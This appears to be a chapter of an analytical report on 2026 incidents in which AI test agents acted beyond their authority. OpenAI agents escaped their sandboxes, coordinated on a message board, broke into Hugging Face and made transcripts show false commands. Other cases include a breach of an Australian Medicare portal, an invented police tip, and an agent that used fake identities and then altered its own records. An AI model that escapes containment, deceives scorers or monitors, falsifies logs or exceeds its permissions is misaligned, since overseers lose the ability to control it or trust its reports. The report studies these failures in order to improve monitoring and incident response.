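Emre Kazim, who runs a company that sells AI oversight software, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that people cannot supervise AI one decision at a time. He wants people to set thresholds for when a system may act alone and when it must escalate or stop, while other AI systems do the monitoring. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the volume of decisions supports his first point. There is less support for leaving the monitoring to AI. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers,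 and a reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's may share its blind spots.

Approval by risk level is a compromise in which the company sorts changes by how much harm they could do and how easily it could undo them, then assigns human review time accordingly. Each review still gets 18 minutes in the table.

| Risk | Examples | Changes a week | Approval | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
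| Low | Wording, tests, documentation | 400 | Automated checks, and a person reviews a random 5% | 6 |
| Medium | Ordinary features that are easy to roll back | 180 | One reviewer | 54 |
| High | Deleting data, changing permissions, checkout code | 40 | Two reviewers | 24 |
| Total | | 620 | | 84 |

The work now fits into 90 hours, and the most dangerous changes get more attention than before, but nobody reads 380 of the 400 low-risk changes. If four of the 400 in a given week contain a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The sample is better for discovering, over a few months, that the company has been classifying risky changes as low-risk.

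Neither the author nor the agent should choose the category, because the author wants the change released and the agent's description may be wrong. Fixed rules can sort most changes. For example, any command that deletes live records is high-risk, even if the change is small and sounds routine. The rules depend on accurate information about the systems. At Replit, a rule that let an agent delete test data freely would have allowed this deletion too, because the test data and the live data were in the same place. A company should separate its test and live data before it relaxes any approvals.

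Sorting by consequence also avoids having to decide what counts as "AI-assisted". The Amazon engineer who followed the wiki advice might not have called the resulting change AI-assisted, so a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work could have missed it. A rule that every change to checkout needs two reviewers would apply whether the idea came from an agent, an old wiki page or the engineer.

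## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

Replit's agent deleted the database of an app it had permission to change. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

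OpenAI recorded almost everything the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote out before they acted, but nobody was monitoring that reasoning during the tests. OpenAI's staff noticed related behavior three times before the attack, but they let the tests continue or restarted them.

### A hacking test that spread beyond its sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products.

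*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

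Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server from which the agents could install software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another on this server, and that flaws in it let them reach the internet. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in.

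OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face's summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

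| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the package server, rebuild it and restart the tests | |
| 11–13 July | Does not detect the attack | Agents break in, and the security team cuts them off on 13 July |
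| 16 July | | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data | |
| 19 July | A third alert leads staff to start shutting the tests down | |
| 20 July | Connects its agents with the attack | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
| 21 July | Discloses its role | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as METR and Redwood's investigation | |

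### Where the warnings stopped

OpenAI does not say whom the team told about what it saw in May. On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff restoring it on 5 July found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the server offline, removed the credentials the agents had used, blocked the routes they knew about and built a replacement. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand its significance. But its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

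The warning of 27 June seems to have gone no further than the people on call, whereas Colleen Taylor's warning about Robodebt at least reached the head of her department. All three alerts, including the one on 19 July, came at a weekend, when fewer senior staff are usually at work. OpenAI does not give this as a cause.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so a network scan could look like normal work. Staff could learn little from suspicious behavior alone, so they needed a rule about where the agents could act. A scan on a shared network should have ended the run, even though the same scan inside an agent's own sandbox could be harmless.

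The response on 5 July was quicker and more thorough, but it dealt mainly with the server. The agents went back to the same benchmark and still tended to look for ways around it. By 8 July they had found another route to the internet and built a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

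### Records that nobody was reading

Before the attack, OpenAI used monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The transcripts recorded the reasoning, but nobody looked at it until after the attack.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, an advantage the system would not have had in July. The claim also omits how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. An alert alone would not have been enough, because the alert on 27 June did reach people who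 could have recommended stopping the test.

Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Several of its security tools detected signs of the attack, according to the summary of its technical timeline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). But nobody combined these signs or raised their priority while the agents were moving through its systems, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

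### Why the victim disclosed first

Hugging Face could see the damage on its own servers. It says it first detected the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the agents lost access, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company did not know which model that system used.

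OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems, which OpenAI describes as separate activity from the Hugging Face break-in. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind.

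While investigating this, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favorite detail of the story.

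OpenAI therefore identified its agents because they went on to attack OpenAI too. Had they stopped on 13 July, it might have taken longer, although the server name in Hugging Face's records would probably have led its investigators to OpenAI in the end. Each company had half of the evidence when they first spoke on 17 July. If OpenAI had searched its agents' transcripts for "Hugging Face" that day, it would have found the attack immediately. (Whether any law required OpenAI to report it is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

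### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face started with its platform logs. While shutting the attack down, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used as a base. It matched the two sets of logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Many of the agents' messages were encrypted. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the key.

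Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models from other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

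Wijk and colleagues faced a much larger mass of data at OpenAI. They worked in roughly this order:

1. OpenAI copied the part of the package server that had served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and folders.
2. The agents had begun their messages with the letters "zz", which picked out about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send.
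3. The investigators reassembled the fragments and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With the entries they could not fully sort, the total came to more than 70,000.
4. OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the board and supplied their transcripts. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 in total, with the agents' reasoning included.
5. They traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had created each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

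The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Some transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, so the investigators also delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive.

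Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the analysis agents lied, but they could not rule it out. Having another developer's model and a human reader each analyze the same random sample of transcripts would have been a useful check. OpenAI would have had to let an outside model read the transcripts, and it might well have refused because it treated parts of them as commercially sensitive.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

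METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more data each time they pointed out gaps.

OpenAI also agreed on seven questions with the investigators, set the dates the investigation would cover and kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. Their private report to the company had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their concern not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

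The agreed questions concerned how the agents behaved. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and the agents' behavior during training in May and June. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff did on 27 June and 5 July. By contrast, the law firm that investigated Cruise could question staff about who knew what, but it was working for the company.

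The investigators could not answer some questions even within the agreed scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to systems that ran the package server. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had edited the board, but could not rule it out. A record of every change, stored somewhere the agents could not reach, would have shown whether they had.

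They also could not test their explanations by running new experiments on the main research model, such as giving it a similar task with one condition changed, because OpenAI had encrypted the model and locked it away. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but OpenAI could have kept one copy for supervised tests on machines with no network connection.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to also cover root causes, such as whether a particular training run taught a model to misbehave, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Six days was enough for a detailed account of what the agents did, but much too short to investigate root causes and remedies.

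### The agents' written reasoning as evidence

A model of this kind writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. This reasoning helps to produce the action, so it is better evidence of why an agent acted than an explanation given afterwards, like the one from Replit's agent. The chain of thought may still be incomplete or misleading.

The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer might check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for a way to deceive the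 scorer, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The reasoning suggests that the agents were not only seeking the answers, so to prevent similar attacks OpenAI needs to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, as well as hide the answers better. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

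Many agents also identified the attack in their reasoning as outside their task, but went ahead. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" A log of only this exchange and the command that followed would have made the action look approved. Some agents refused, and one called the board "clearly infrastructure hacking" before leaving it.

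The record of the agents' actions was in some ways less reliable than the record of their reasoning. Some agents learned to make their transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print the word "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The ones they found were all small experiments, but a more skillful forgery would be harder to detect, and digital signatures would not expose it.

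OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Those logs may be different from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. If they are the same, the two accounts conflict.

The agents do not seem to have tried to falsify their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One agent wrote "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", and the investigators suggest that the models may have learned in training that scorers ignore this text. That protection would be fragile, because a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning for reasons like this, but it can safely rely on its new monitors only while its models keep writing down their plans in a form that others can understand, which it should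 test separately for each new model.

### From lessons to decisions

OpenAI changed its rules in several of the areas where it had failed. The table lists its main decisions as of 26 August, with a judgment on what each leaves unresolved.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning | Monitoring is compulsory for all training and tests in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools | How many alerts are false, and whether staff will start to ignore them |
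| Staff saw a warning and let the test run | After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Who decides which alerts are the most severe |
| Staff had no quick way to stop every affected test | OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type of task or agent | The tools were unfinished |
| The package server gave agents a way out | Stronger sandboxes, with two independent layers of network controls | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
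| Agents kept trying to complete impossible tasks | Training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Whether they will also stop in unfamiliar situations |

On 19 July, the 30-minute rule would have prevented agents from using stolen credentials to read 956 passwords and keys. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so the tests would have paused at 12:33. Instead, the agents read the passwords and keys at 14:43, and staff did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37.

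The rule might have been less effective on 11 July. The first leak from a Hugging Face server came just 26 minutes before its production credentials appeared on the message board. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. To stop an attack that fast, they would have to act on earlier signs, such as agents searching for passwords, or let software pause the run automatically. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

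It is also uncertain whether the rule would have covered the alert on 27 June. The rule is part of the system that monitors reasoning, while that alert came from a network security tool and may not have counted as severe. OpenAI plans to define which behaviors require escalation, including unauthorized communication between agents. If that definition applies to every kind of alert, on-call staff could no longer choose to let such a test continue.

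OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the new safeguards. Monitoring had to cover all tool use by OpenAI's then unreleased Astra models, including during everyday use inside the company. Other research could resume only case by case, once it met the new requirements.

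OpenAI took longer than it should have to stop the research model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but six days later it found another version still running. A company can't reliably withdraw a model's authorization unless it knows where every copy is.

OpenAI describes what staff are "expected" to do, but outsiders will find it hard to tell from this whether the changes work. They would learn much more if OpenAI published how many severe alerts it received each month, how many were false, how long staff took to pause each run, and who approved the restart.

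### A safety case as a form of authorization

The decision to restart on 7 July seems to have depended mostly on whether staff had fixed the server. A stricter approach would require a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. The people who want to run the system have to show that it is safe enough before it can run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same principle to a single alarm.

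For the restart, a safety case would have needed to support at least three claims:

1. The agents cannot get out of their sandboxes.
2. If they do get out, someone will notice before they cause serious harm.
3. Whoever notices will stop the test.

On 6 July OpenAI had some evidence for the first claim. It had blocked the routes it knew about, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. It had little evidence for the second claim, because nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The evidence was against the third, since staff had noticed the message board on 27 June and let the test continue. A reviewer who asked about all three claims would probably have delayed the restart.

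The main objection is that a safety case can be wrong. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, so its engineers might have defended the first claim in good faith, but agents had disproved it by 8 July. This is a good reason not to let any case depend on containment alone. A company may also leave out inconvenient facts when it writes its own case, much as the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The reviewer should therefore be able to read the company's incident records directly. OpenAI's remedies went through an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. These bodies could act as the reviewer if they saw every alert as well as the summaries.

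The review should come before a large training run, as well as before a test or a release. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May, and OpenAI found that training rewarded some of this behavior. By the July tests, the model had been learning to work around its restrictions for weeks.

A safety case is most useful if new evidence can cancel it. The alert of 27 June contradicted the claim that the agents could not leave their sandboxes. If the alert had cancelled the safety case, the test would have lost its authorization that day, and someone would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to continue.

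## Agent actions discovered weeks or months later

Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI agents' attack within days, but discovery can take much longer when the affected organization doesn't notice. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched stored records of their agents' work and found unauthorized acts up to 13 months old.

Each of these delays consists of the time the company takes to notice the act, then to work out what happened, and then to tell the people affected. These periods have different causes, and most of them can be measured in the best-documented case.

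### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes totals and averages from the data of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The website is run by Services Australia, the agency that, under an earlier name, ran Robodebt.

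OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. The model then discovered that it could run commands on the Medicare portal's server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read source code and internal files, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

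Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about it. For about a month nobody was even looking, because OpenAI started to review its earlier training and tests only after the Hugging Face attack. That review covered billions of runs, and the security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August, which may be the same day in California.)

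OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of contacting ministers.

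The extra month did not produce an accurate notice. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A briefing for the Australian minister then repeated this reassurance, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Getting the facts first has some value, since a vague warning can send a security team after the wrong problem. But Services Australia needed only a few days to confirm the flaw once it had a description, so a short message in mid-August naming the portal and the flaw would probably have been enough. Until the agency heard about the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it too.

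The remaining five days passed inside Services Australia. OpenAI had written to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and staff first saw the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later. A weekend followed, and on Monday a manager told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The agency's testers confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until the following Saturday.

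The way OpenAI described the problem may have slowed the agency as much as the choice of inbox. That inbox is a normal place to report a weakness that somebody could use, but OpenAI's model had already used this weakness, which called for an incident response from the start.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now informs affected organizations even when it has only partial information. It has done so once already, after another hack, when it alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring. This warning is better evidence that the monitoring works than OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have caught the June breach, but it is only one case.

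### Could the portal's own logs have revealed the breach?

Services Australia may well have had evidence of the breach all along. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Web servers normally log blocked requests. On 18 September, the agency's security staff were reviewing logs to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI reported, so some records from June had presumably survived.

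But nobody had used them to find a break-in. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Albanese said the government's investigation would also look into why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Whether better attention would have been enough depends on what the logs contained. A basic web server log lists the time, the sender's address, the page requested and whether the server accepted the request. It often leaves out the content of submitted forms, which can carry commands like these. In such a log, the breach might look like a series of refused requests followed by ordinary visits.

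A record of changes to the server's files would have been more useful. A statistics site changes mainly when staff publish new figures, so an alarm should go off when a file that no employee created appears before dawn on a Friday. But the portal was an old system with no personal records, so it is understandable that nobody had set up that kind of monitoring.

### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

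On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the models had been told they could not reach the internet, but that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. One unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic considered this encouraging but said it needed to do more testing.

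On 9 October the company described a further set of cases, which it regards as less serious. It had identified most of them by searching stored transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's description of the search, which began in July and widened in stages:

1. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests, in which internet access was supposed to be off.
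2. It extended the search to many other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those with deliberate access. It looked first for incidents as severe as the July break-ins and has found none so far.
3. It then looked for milder cases in which a model had used real websites or systems in ways the company did not intend.

The visa applications are a milder example. A State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 applications through the department's live website in August 2025 and another in May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the department did not process any of the 20 because they were incomplete. Anthropic's own account does not name the agency, but it describes a test consistent with this, in which a model had to fill in a practice version of a government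 form. When that was unavailable, the model found the real website and submitted the real form.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting of someone near the scene. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not cover forms. The website's spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

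The order of the search probably explains much of that delay. The tip involved no break-in, so a search for hacking would have missed it. Reviewers could recognize the problem only if they knew that the website was real and that the model had made up the sighting.

### What a transcript search can miss

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no case like OpenAI's on an Australian government website. People cannot read that many transcripts, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones, and it will miss some and flag others that are harmless.

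Suppose 300 out of 300 million transcripts contain an unauthorized act. The scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest. It will return 270 real cases and about 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts will contain an unauthorized act. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 2,500 hours. The scanner would also miss 30 real cases, and nobody would know which ones. Anthropic could shorten the list by making the scanner stricter, but the scanner would then miss more real cases, starting with the milder ones.

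Planting known examples would measure the miss rate better than a random sample, which would almost certainly contain no cases at a rate of one per million transcripts. If Anthropic added 200 transcripts of staged misconduct and the scanner found 180, the scanner's catch rate would be about 90%, give or take four points. That result would apply only to misconduct resembling the staged examples, and probably no one would have thought to stage a false murder tip.

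A search can also fail to go back far enough. OpenAI's search covers tests since November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it would not find an event from August 2025. A company also cannot search transcripts it has deleted. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems, the record of the first 19 visa forms would have been deleted long before anyone looked for it. Some of OpenAI's agents also made their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another, and a search of the text alone might not catch this.

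Searching for agent actions long after they happen is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which uses about 7,000 specialized processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data. Monitoring each run as it happens also costs money, but it can prevent further actions as well as detect those already taken.

Both companies have since restricted what agents can reach during tests. Anthropic has limited some kinds of internet access and says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. OpenAI has blocked the live internet in the research environments involved and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. An agent can read a saved copy of a visa form or a police appeal, but it cannot submit anything to the real agency. This makes the tests less realistic, because some tasks can only be tested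 properly on websites that respond.

### The UK institute's tests in July

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a problem of this kind much sooner. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all directed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two.

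In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also left notes and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs were not independent and are weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the software project. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

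That hour is impressive, but it is counted from the alert, and the agents' unsanctioned behavior had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The monitor was a general security tool that flagged an unusual route for data, and AISI acknowledges that it had nothing designed to watch the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so such a tool might not have flagged fake identities and misleading messages sent over an ordinary connection. AISI is now auditing its earlier tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

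The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly written task made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A company that uses the same models with their normal safeguards should expect a much lower rate than 10 incidents in 122 runs.

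AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had introduced tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. By 1 October it had finished the first phase of that work and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access used to be the default, but staff now have to justify it for each test.

### The delays compared

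For Australia, the table gives local dates for where the act took place. Other dates are as the source reports them. The intervals are calculated from these dates.

| Case | Act | Operator noticed | Operator told those affected | Time to notice | Time from noticing to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 (Information Age) | By 12 August (Information Age) | 10 September (Information Age) | 54 days | 29 days |
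| 19 visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 (PJ Media) | Late September 2026 (NDTV Profit) | 8 October (PJ Media) | About 13 months | One to two weeks |
| One more visa form (Anthropic) | May 2026 (PJ Media) | Late September (NDTV Profit) | 8 October (PJ Media) | Four to five months | One to two weeks |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 (PJ Media) | 28 September (PJ Media) | 7 October (PJ Media) | 72 days | 9 days |
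| UK tests (AISI) | From 25 July 2026 (AISI) | 28 July (AISI) | Before its report in August (AISI) | Up to 3 days | About a month at most |

Ranking the organizations by time to notice would be a mistake, because AISI had 122 runs to watch while OpenAI had billions to search. A long delay can also indicate a thorough search, since a company that never looked at its records from August 2025 would have no 13-month delay to report. Published delays may well grow as companies search further back, even while their monitoring improves. The table also excludes acts that nobody has found.

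The time between noticing an incident and reporting it is a fairer measure, because it depends mostly on the company's own decisions. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police about a tip that no detective had seen, and OpenAI took 29 days to report a flaw that was still open.

### Why affected organizations need their own records

For most of the summer, only people at OpenAI, the company that had caused the breach, could have told Services Australia about it. If the agency had kept its own records, it might have found the breach first, and it could have checked what OpenAI said. An agency that accepted the September email as complete would have had no reason to replace any credentials.

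Some questions cannot be answered from the AI company's records. OpenAI's agents also used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contact with this and two other sites as apparently normal. OpenAI has since said it is unclear how much of the information they queried should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the Victorian agency that runs the system. Victoria has to settle this, and it needs to know which requests the agents made and what its system sent back.

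The agent must not be able to edit these records. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In Australia, the model could run commands and write files on the portal's server, so it might have been able to alter logs stored there. Nothing public suggests that it did, but logs on that server alone could not rule it out.

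The usual remedy is to send each log entry immediately to a separate machine, where the server cannot change it. An intruder that takes over the portal can still send false entries or stop sending them, but the record of how it got in is already on the separate machine. If entries suddenly stop arriving, that is a reason to investigate. The separate machine needs different passwords, or an agent that has collected the portal's credentials may be able to log in there too.

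The affected organization can also combine its log with the AI company's transcript, as Hugging Face did when it matched its platform logs with logs recovered from the agents. A transcript may show what the agent tried and why, while the server's log shows how the server responded. To allow this matching, the AI company's first notice should include exact times with the time zone, the internet addresses the agent used and the requests it sent. In the Medicare case, the date of the breach depends on which time zone is used.

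Small organizations can keep logs even if they can't afford a security team to watch their website all night, because storing a log is much cheaper than watching it. A site with 50,000 requests a day, at 500 bytes each, produces about 14 gigabytes in 18 months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Addresses in the log may count as personal data, so the organization should restrict who can read it and delete it on schedule. Even if nobody looks at the log in the meantime, the organization can use it to check the facts when an AI company writes a year later.

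Kwon suggested at the hearing that Australian organizations should invest more in protecting their websites, because others may use agents to attack them on purpose. The advice is sound, but Services Australia could reasonably object to paying to detect mistakes in a test it never agreed to join.

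## Reporting and investigating incidents at AI developers

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which address to write to and what to put in the email. On 16 October 2026, ten days after its chief strategy officer answered questions about those choices in Sydney, three US agencies published advice on how developers should handle such cases. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new term for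 AI.)

### What counts as a control incident

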